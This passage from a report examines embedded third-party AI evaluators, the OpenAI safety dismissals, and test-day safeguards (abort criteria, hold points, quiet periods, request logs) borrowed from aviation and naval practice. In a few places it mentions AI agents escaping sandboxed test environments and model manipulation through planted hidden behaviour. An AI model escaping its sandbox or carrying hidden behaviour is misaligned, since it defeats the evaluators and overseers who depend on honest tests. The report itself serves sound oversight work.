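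The ban on working for two developers at once could also have awkward effects. If it applied only to individuals, an organisation could send different people to each company. If it applied to whole organisations, METR might have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and would then depend more on the one it chose. Evaluators who can compare two developers are also more likely to notice when one does something unusual.

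### Three dismissals

Embedded evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment employees. Two of them say the company cited their contact with outside safety organisations as the reason.

Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warning that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

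Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied doing. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he called the dismissals "pretextual". According to Koch, the third employee, Jasmine Wang, gave a different account, saying she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an IT error at OpenAI, and had reported it within minutes.

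OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described, but gave no details. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

These accounts contradict each other less than the public argument suggests. A company could dismiss someone over what he told METR without objecting to his views on safety, and OpenAI's denial is consistent with that. Whether Korbak and Balesni shared something they shouldn't have remains in dispute. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI punished a real breach or punished people for doing their jobs unless they know what the two allegedly disclosed and which policy forbade it.

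Either way, the dismissals could make employees more cautious with evaluators. In a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the three wrote that the company's communications about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. Engineers have good reason to say as little as possible if they read that the company's main contact for METR was fired over how he talked to METR and can't find out what he did wrong.

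### What an employee says over lunch

The November agreements set some rules for these conversations, and Apollo has explained its own in the most detail. OpenAI selects which employees Apollo's researchers may speak to, though Apollo can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches the researchers, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

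Apollo also can't publish something just because an employee said it. Suppose the engineer in the invented test tells an Apollo researcher over lunch that his team gave the model a sixth attempt. To use this, Apollo must either confirm it independently by finding the extra attempt in the logs or ask OpenAI to formally attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

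The rule protects OpenAI against the publication of rumours and Apollo against an employee who has misremembered. It should work reasonably well for a sixth attempt, which leaves a record, but it works badly for claims of pressure. If the engineer says his manager made it obvious that the model had to pass by Thursday, there may be no log to confirm it, and OpenAI can hardly attest to what a manager's tone implied. A request for attestation could also reveal who had talked, if only two or three people knew.

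Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An approved list makes that less likely, because it will tend to contain people the company already considers relevant. The engineer who knows about the sixth attempt could be on another team. If he comes forward on his own, the researchers have to tell his employer before they can hear him out fully.

### Can an insider stay independent?

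The usual objection to embedding evaluators is that it invites capture, meaning that they may gradually come to serve the interests of the company they are supposed to examine. An evaluator needs the company's permission to enter, may want to come back, spends months among its engineers and might like a job there. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up in return for their privileged access. Mother Jones also notes that OpenAI and its assessors call the assessments "collaborations".

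Goodfire's work with OpenAI looks more like consulting than an outside check on the company, although it may well make OpenAI's models safer. Goodfire will help OpenAI debug its training runs and improve its models' alignment. It also plans to publish what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down.

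The reply to the objection is that evaluators who stay outside can verify very little. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test whether the final version of the model's safeguards worked. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own testing confirmed this. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word for it. The institute has plenty of technical expertise and doesn't depend on OpenAI for money, but it couldn't verify the fix without access to the right version of the model.

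This reply is a convincing argument for access, but it doesn't justify every condition attached to that access. OpenAI could let Apollo read training records without choosing which employees Apollo meets. The most useful proposals therefore try to make evaluators less dependent on the developer while keeping them inside the company.

Disclosure is the easiest of these, and the pilots already include some. Transluce will publish what it asked to see, what OpenAI allowed or refused, and how that affected its conclusions. It will also describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Disclosure lets readers take into account the pressure on an evaluator, though it doesn't remove that pressure. It also gives a developer a reason to refuse less, because each refusal will appear in the report.

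Cooling-off periods limit where an evaluator can work next. OpenAI lists them among its protocols, together with disclosures of conflicts of interest. A rule that keeps evaluators from joining a rival protects the developer's secrets. But an evaluator who hopes for a job at OpenAI has a reason to assess the company leniently, and only a rule that keeps evaluators from joining the developer they have just assessed removes that reason. The drawback is that few people have the skills for this work, and some would refuse it if it closed off their best career options.

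Evaluators' financial dependence on developers is harder to fix. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, and OpenAI covers only computing, equipment and desks. Anthropic says it is funding Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that in the long run money "should come from pooled or government sources". With a pool, developers would pay into a common fund and someone else would pay the evaluators from it. As the Gujarat researchers recognised, this still leaves the problem of who picks the evaluator, and Anthropic and OpenAI both picked their own.

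### Pledges and legal duties

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI executives signed on 29 September 2026, includes a commitment to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI says its pilots support that commitment, according to ITPro. The accord is a voluntary, one-page document, though Trump called it "morally binding". It doesn't specify how the reviews should work, so a developer could arguably comply by hiring a friendly firm for a week.

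California legislators have considered making evaluators answer to the state as well as to their clients. The 2025 text of one bill, AB 1405, would require people who audit AI systems under state law to enrol with a state agency from January 2027. An early version of another, SB 813, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and given developers that got a certificate some protection in lawsuits. Enrolment would make it easier to complain about a bad auditor. Certification would give developers more reason to want an audit, but also to want a lenient one.

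European law goes further on testing. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this duty a year later. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Those that sign it agree to use qualified independent evaluators alongside their own staff, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or they search in good time and can't find anyone suitable. But the code doesn't require them to let evaluators work on site or choose whom to question, so developers that follow it can still settle those terms by contract.

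## Which safeguards keep observers from weakening a test?

A contract can settle what an outside observer may see, but someone still has to run the test while the observer is there. Airlines, navies and nuclear plants have rules for this. Regulators and commanders wrote some of them after the accidents off Perpignan and Hawaii. Most of the rules are cheap and sensible, but evidence for them is limited because the people who adopted them after an accident seldom measured whether they worked.

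### Limits written before the visitors arrive

Stopping a test in front of visitors is awkward because they will want to know why. An abort criterion, a condition written in advance under which staff must stop, removes most of the awkwardness because the engineer only has to point to it. The crew at Perpignan hadn't agreed on one for the stall check.

Europe took more than ten years to turn that lesson into law. David and Sartorius report that the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, issued a bulletin on such flights two years after the crash. The European Commission adopted binding rules in July 2019. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/1384* cites the Perpignan accident as a reason for them.

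The rules put a flight in "Level A" if the crew expects to use emergency procedures or has to prove that a backup system or safety device works. The stall check would qualify. Before a Level A flight in a complex aircraft, the operator must write a flight programme. It must also describe its procedures in a manual, explain them to the relevant staff and give the regulator a copy of the manual. EASA (2021) published a template for the manual, with headings for crew responsibilities, information to air traffic control, in-flight briefings and "limits not to be exceeded", most of which match something that went wrong off Perpignan.

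The version for simpler aircraft contains a rule that every tester could use. Before the flight, the crew must treat the system they are checking as potentially unreliable and agree on precautions. Following this rule would have required the crew at Perpignan to discuss what to do if the stall safeguard didn't respond.

However, written limits are easy to ignore. Air New Zealand's programme already listed the speeds that nobody read out, and the Greeneville's captain broke his own standing orders. A limit is more likely to work if the procedure also specifies when someone reads it aloud.

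Limits can also be too strict. Suppose an AI test consists of 120 attempts, each with a 2 per cent chance of a harmless software crash, and the plan requires staff to stop at the first crash. They would have to stop about 91 per cent of their tests (1 − 0.98¹²⁰). They would soon learn to ignore the rule, and perhaps more important rules as well.

### Who is qualified, and who may come along

European rules require the captain of a Level A flight in a complex aircraft to take a training course. A captain who trained in a simulator must also fly at least one such flight as the monitoring pilot or an observer before commanding one. The syllabus in EASA's *Annex IX to ED Decision 2019/019/R* (2019) covers persons on board, the division of tasks, decision-making and the briefing of all participants. The pilots at Perpignan had no such training.

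Pilots who had captained a Level A flight before the rules took effect get credit for the course and need only a briefing on the changes. This kept experienced crews flying, but a single earlier flight is enough to qualify, even if the pilot improvised throughout.

The rules on passengers are oddly uneven. The captain of a simpler aircraft on a non-commercial flight must leave behind anyone he doesn't need for the check. The operator of an airliner sets its own policy, according to the British CAA's *SPO.SPEC.MCF.125 Crew composition and persons on board*. Airliners must normally carry an extra pilot or specialist in the cockpit to help the crew. EASA simplified the provisions on persons aboard and relaxed the crew requirements after consulting on an earlier draft.

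An airline could therefore still put an owner's pilot in the observer's seat, and he might even count as the required helper. That is defensible, because the crew at Perpignan needed help with the checks. The improvement is that someone now has to define his job and brief him on it beforehand. (The definition of a check flight refers to checks after maintenance and doesn't mention handing an aircraft back to its owner. An airline might argue that a flight purely for acceptance falls outside the rules.)

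Having fewer people in the room during an AI test means fewer interruptions and fewer witnesses to a failure. A customer who can't judge the procedure could watch a video feed instead. He may trust the result a little less, which is a drawback for a company that wants to sell to him. A developer could also abuse the rule limiting attendance by deciding that the government evaluator isn't needed, so the plan should name her as a participant.

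### Quiet periods

Since 1981, a rule meant to prevent distraction has barred American airline crews from all non-essential work and talk during critical phases of flight. These are taxiing, take-off, landing and any other flying below 10,000 feet except cruise.

The FAA's *Elimination of Duties and Activities of Flight Crewmembers* (1981) draws on a review of 475 incident reports from July 1976 to March 1980 in which distraction appeared to have caused an error. It also cites accidents that happened after the crew had been chatting, including a 1978 collision over San Diego. The reports are good evidence that distraction causes mistakes, but they don't show how common such mistakes were, since nobody counted the flights on which crews chatted and landed safely. Accident investigators had concluded that the conversation did not cause the San Diego collision, although they thought it showed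 the danger of such talk.

Several airlines and other commenters wanted quiet periods to remain voluntary. The FAA replied that it had already tried to encourage them on that basis, with incomplete success. AI developers may have the same problem, because their rules for visitors are voluntary where they exist at all.

The FAA gave way on other points. Its first draft applied to every phase of flight except cruise, which would have restricted crews' conversation for most of a short flight. One commenter argued that conversation keeps pilots alert. The FAA saw "considerable merit" in this argument and narrowed the rule partly because of it.

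Another comment concerned off-duty crew in the cockpit's spare seat. The FAA responded by making the captain responsible for stopping distracting activity by anyone in the cockpit, and added that an inspector's presence alone does not break the rule. The same arrangement would suit an AI test. The evaluator could watch the isolation check and the start of the scored run, but would save her questions for later.

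The eCFR's *§ 121.542 Flight crewmember duties* (1981) has also restricted personal phones and laptops at the pilots' stations since 2014. An AI lab would need a similar restriction, because a message from the sales team can distract an engineer as easily as a guest can.

A quiet period would probably have helped in the Superjet's cockpit, where the conversation had nothing to do with the flight. It wouldn't have prevented the exchange at Perpignan, because the pilots were discussing the check itself. A quiet period could also discourage someone from mentioning a real problem. The FAA says cabin crew may report a serious illness but not a broken coffee maker, and that training should help them tell the difference. Visitors to an AI lab have no such training, so they should be told at the start that they can always interrupt to raise a safety concern.

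### Escorts and a timetable with room in it

Before the Greeneville's collision, the Navy had no rules on how many visitors could stand in a submarine's control room, or when. The NTSB reports that the Pacific submarine force introduced some in August 2003. A crew member with no other duties now escorts each group of four to eight guests, so the Greeneville's 16 guests would have had two to four escorts. Guests may not operate equipment without the force commander's advance approval. The Navy also recommends taking guests to the mess while the crew prepares to come to periscope depth. There they can watch the periscope view on a monitor.

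An escort reduces distraction and also frees the person in command from hosting the observers, which makes that person easier to interrupt. The safety board found that the technician on the Greeneville was reluctant to interrupt the captain while the captain was busy with the guests.

The captain must now submit a schedule of the main events for his superiors to review. The captain testified that he had not hurried to get his guests back on time, but according to the NTSB, he indicated in his 2003 autobiography that he had rushed because they had an appointment ashore. The later account makes the guests' timetable a likelier cause of the shortcuts than his testimony alone suggested, which strengthens the case for reviewing the schedule.

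The Greeneville had a schedule that day, but it left no room for a long lunch. Steep manoeuvres were set for 12:30, the emergency surfacing for 13:00 and the return to a point off Pearl Harbor for 14:00. A reviewer should therefore ask what the crew will drop if they fall an hour behind, and the schedule needs to change if they would drop a safety step.

Any such review can fail if the reviewer is too lenient. The captain's superiors had already waived one Navy rule to let him sail, and a commander could approve a bad schedule in the same way.

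It is hard to tell how well the new rules have worked. The submarine force took guests out 51 times in 2000, and serious accidents on such trips are so rare that it could take decades to detect an improvement.

### Hold points

American nuclear plants use hold points, where a contractor must stop until the owner's representative consents to the work continuing. Under the quality assurance rules in Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations, any step the owner wants to witness must be marked as a hold point in the documents. The rules also require written test procedures with acceptance limits, and staff must make sure before a test that its prerequisites are in place, including suitable instruments and conditions. People can't inspect their own work, and quality staff must have enough independence from cost and schedule pressures to raise problems.

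Here the customer's presence protects the test. The owner's representative can delay the work by withholding consent, and he has good reason to look carefully because the owner remains responsible for the plant's safety. The bank's technology chief in the invented hacking test has no such responsibility and can only make people hurry.

The case for hold points rests mostly on reasoning, because no regulator is likely to let half its plants operate without them as a comparison. Someone who needs a signature before starting a run can't simply forget the check. The escapes from Irregular's test environments in 2026 show what can happen without an effective check.

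The person who signs off at a hold point should see evidence first. For an isolation check, an engineer should try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox and show the head of security the result. If she signs because a partner has assured her that the sandbox is sealed, the hold point has failed. Hold points also delay the test when she is away, so the plan needs a deputy. The plan should include only a few hold points, because people who sign 40 forms a day stop reading them.

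### One director, several people who can stop the test

The captain of the Greeneville commanded the submarine while entertaining his guests. An AI test should have one director who has no part in hosting or sales. Visitors should bring their requests to her, so that junior engineers don't have to refuse someone important.

Putting one person in charge can also make things worse. The Greeneville's captain had full authority and used it to cut the preparations short. According to the NTSB, he told the control room that he had a "good feel" for the nearby ships, which discouraged the crew from checking his judgement.

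It seems better to let several named people stop a test, including a junior engineer and the government evaluator, but to let only the director restart it, after writing down what happened. Customers probably shouldn't be able to stop a test, because one who hoped for a good score could halt a run that was going badly.

This will cause some unnecessary stops. Suppose each stop takes an hour, one in ten reveals a real fault, and a fault nobody catches means repeating a 16-hour test. On average, a stop then saves 1.6 hours and takes one, without counting any harm it prevents to people outside the building. If only one in 20 stops revealed a real fault, the average saving would be 0.8 hours, and the stops would be justified only if they prevented enough of that harm.

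The evidence for stop authority, a formal right to stop the work, comes mainly from accidents in which people had doubts but kept quiet. Nobody knows how many of them would have spoken up if they had held that right. Even with it, the officer of the deck on the Greeneville might have hesitated in front of his captain and the admiral's chief of staff.

### Demonstrations that don't count

Visitors usually want to see the model work, and there is no harm in showing them. The developer can run a second copy of the model on practice tasks, tell the audience that it is a demonstration, and keep the results out of the report. If the model fails, staff can try again as often as they like. The demonstration gives them less reason to bend the rules during the scored run to avoid embarrassment.

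The Perpignan investigators' distinction between checking and demonstrating supports this safeguard. Laboratory experiments on audiences also support it, though less directly. It takes some computing time and an hour or two of staff time. Customers may reasonably suspect that the developer chose easy tasks, so the developer should tell them how it chose.

A demonstration can still be dangerous. The Greeneville's whole voyage was a demonstration, and it took place in waters that other ships were using. An AI agent in a demonstration for guests could escape a badly sealed sandbox as easily as one in a scored run, so the isolation check has to come before both.

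### A log of what visitors ask for

Every request from a visitor should go into a log with the time, the name of the person who asked, the director's answer and her reason. The sixth attempt at task 17 would then appear in the log as either an authorised change or a refused request. The main benefit may be that fewer favours are requested or granted, because a guest who has to put a favour in writing might decide not to ask, and an engineer who has to record it will find it easier to say no.

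A log of requests would have been useful in the 737 MAX test, where regulators and a whistleblower were still arguing more than a year later about the manufacturer's alleged hint to the pilots. But the person who gave the hint might not have thought of it as a request. Such a log misses friendly reminders, raised eyebrows and sighs, which is another reason to keep visitors quiet during critical steps.

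Software should record the time of each event automatically, because people who fill in a log from memory at the end of the day will get the order wrong without meaning to, as the Greeneville's technician apparently did.

### Visits that nobody expects

A developer that knows when an outsider is coming can rehearse the run, pick its most careful engineers and put off an awkward test until after the visit. Unannounced visits make this harder, and the evidence for them is stronger than for any other safeguard here. Fewer patients died in American hospitals during unannounced inspections, and surprise checks were one of the changes that together made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest.

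The hospital staff evidently changed something once the inspection had started. A surprise visit keeps people from preparing, but they can still behave differently once the visitor arrives. To learn what they do when she isn't there, the observer also needs to read the logs of runs she didn't attend, and to choose those runs herself.

The Navy found that inspections can also miss trouble because of how they are scheduled. Its squadrons had tied their formal examinations to each submarine's deployment cycle. The Greeneville was outside the normal cycle while it served as a test platform, and it had gone without a tactical examination since 1998. The Navy now evaluates every submarine regularly. In late 2001 and early 2002, two or three vessels left late because inspectors found them unready. An officer told investigators that the Navy had almost "overcorrected", but the delays also suggest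 that the inspections had some effect.

A developer can't let unvetted visitors into a secure building, and tests happen only when there is a model to test. A workable compromise is to clear the evaluator in advance, give her the list of planned runs, and let her choose on the morning of a run whether to attend. This fails if staff can reschedule the run once they see her name at reception.

### What AI bodies have proposed

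Three documents set out how outsiders should take part in AI tests, but none covers how being observed affects the people running the tests.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on three workshops and consultations with a total of 39 experts, and was supported by Google. Its matrix sets types of access against security risks, such as theft of the model, accidental leaks and stolen passwords, and rates most combinations low, medium or high. According to these ratings, which the paper describes as indicative, outsiders who can change the model's internals pose the greatest risk overall, while those who only send prompts or see evaluation results pose among the least.

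The matrix helps readers judge the risks an outsider could pose to the developer, but it has no column for how her presence could affect the test. The closest column is model manipulation, which includes planting hidden behaviour in a model. Hurel and colleagues rate this risk high for anyone who can change the model's internals, but their table of countermeasures has no row for it.

Some of their countermeasures would still help. They recommend vetting evaluators, logging their sessions and requiring prompt notice of incidents. The logs would record what an evaluator did, though probably not what an engineer did to please her. They also recommend that login credentials expire automatically, which is good security but creates a deadline. If an evaluator's access ends at midnight and a machine crashes at ten, she has a strong reason not to rerun the test. The plan should specify who can extend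 her access and how quickly.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes what leading developers do and doesn't set a standard. Outsiders may confirm a developer's results, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. Of these roles, confirming results is the closest to checking whether the test procedure was sound. The report lists three ways to do it: repeating tests, reviewing the methods, and tracing the reasoning from the results to the decision.

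None of these safeguards would reliably catch the sixth attempt at task 17. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a review of methods can't catch errors that arise only while a test is running, and that documents describe what staff intended to do. Repeating the test wouldn't help much either. If the model has a 67 per cent chance of solving each of 24 tasks, its total will typically vary by two or three from run to run by chance, which is enough to hide one extra success.

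The AI Security Institute comes closest to using written plans as a safeguard, since it approves its experiments before it gets access to a model. It also limits information to staff who need it, and has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, which would reduce the pressure of a launch date. It offers these ideas to start a conversation, not as firm recommendations.

The institute wants developers to be able to guarantee that they won't log its tests, to protect the integrity of its evaluations. A developer that kept every prompt could prepare its next model for the same questions. This request conflicts with full logging, but both aims can be met if the evaluator keeps the record of her own prompts and the developer logs what its staff did and what anyone asked them to change.

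| Safeguard | Hurel and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written plan and abort criteria | Defined scope of access; no abort criteria | Documented methods; no abort criteria | Approved plan; no abort criteria |
| Limits on who takes part | Vetting and need-to-know access | Expertise and security requirements | Named lists of staff by role |
| Quiet periods | None | None | None |
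| Hold points during the test | None; security assessment before access | None | None |
| Director and stop authority | None | None | None |
| Separate demonstrations | None | None | None; separate tasks for tuning and scoring |
| Log of visitors' requests | Logs of evaluators' sessions | None | None |
| Unannounced visits | None | None | None |

The gaps are understandable because all three documents are mainly about evaluators who test a model themselves, often from their own offices, and Hurel and colleagues leave government regulators out of their scope. In August 2026, Anthropic asked its outside testers to check the sandbox before each evaluation, which is closer to a hold point than anything in the table. The missing rules will matter more as evaluators move into developers' offices.

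### A two-day test and a flight at five

Suppose a developer tests a new AI agent on 24 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The developer runs 12 tasks a day, and at 20 attempts an hour, each day's 60 attempts take three hours. If the agent solves 15 or more tasks, the plan requires stronger safeguards before release. A government evaluator and the bank's technology chief both attend. On the second day, the technology chief has to leave for the airport at three to catch a five o'clock flight.

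The first day goes well. The director reads out the abort criteria at nine, the sandbox passes its isolation check, and the head of security consents to the run. After the scored tasks, the customer watches a demonstration on a separate, equally isolated copy. When the agent fails a practice task, staff let it try again, and nobody objects because the result doesn't count.

On the second morning, an engineer tries to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox, and the connection works.

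| Time | What happens | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The isolation check fails | Abort criterion: nobody starts the agent. Hold point: the head of security withholds consent |
| 9:10 | The customer asks what is wrong | Escort: a colleague takes him to another room and explains. Quiet period: the evaluator stays but saves her questions |
| 9:15 | Engineers look for the fault | Log: they record each change to the sandbox. The director also has them search the first day's network records |
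| 11:00 | They find that an overnight update opened the connection; the first day's records show no outside traffic | Written plan: the first day's results stand, and the report will mention the fault |
| 11:30 | The customer suggests starting on the tasks most like his bank's systems during the repair | Director: she refuses. Log: she records the request and her reason |
| 12:00 | The engineers finish the repair | Hold point: someone who didn't make the repair repeats the whole check |
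| 12:45 | The sandbox passes | Hold point: the head of security looks at the result and consents |
| 12:50 | The customer asks for three attempts per task instead of five | Director: she refuses, because the plan specifies five. Log: she records this too |
| 13:00 | The scored run begins | Quiet period: no questions while staff start the run and confirm that it is working |
| 15:00 | The customer leaves | Escort: a colleague sees him out and promises the final results. Nobody gives him a provisional score |
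| 16:00 | The run ends | Written plan: staff score it by the rule they chose beforehand |
| 17:00 | His flight leaves | Nothing in the test depends on it |
| 17:30 | Staff finish scoring | Log: the director and the evaluator compare their records and note any disagreement |

The request at 12:50 is the most tempting. With three attempts per task, the second day's run would take 1.8 hours and finish at about 14:48, just in time for the customer to see the end. It sounds like a small favour, since the agent would still attempt every task.

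But shortening the test could change the decision about the model. If the agent has a 20 per cent chance of success on each attempt, it solves about 67 per cent of tasks with five attempts and 49 per cent with three. Over the two days, it would solve an average of about 16.1 tasks in the full test, above the threshold of 15, but only about 13.9 in the shortened one. The developer would then probably release the model without the stronger safeguards, because the test had been shortened to fit a visitor's flight.

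The request at 11:30 is worse, although it would save more time. The agent would be attacking practice machines while it had an open route to real ones, which is how several of the escapes in 2026 happened.

An unannounced visit would have done little to protect this test, since both visitors were invited weeks ahead. But it would help the evaluator find out whether the developer runs the same check at nine in the morning when she isn't there. She could ask for the isolation records of the last 20 runs and pick a few to examine.

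The rules cannot prevent every delay. The engineers might have needed until three to repair the sandbox, and the run would then have ended after six, or the second check might also have failed. The plan should therefore include a spare third day, with staff and computing time already booked and the evaluator's access valid until the end of that day. Without a spare day, the director would face the same pressure at six o'clock that she had resisted at lunchtime, this time from her own colleagues.
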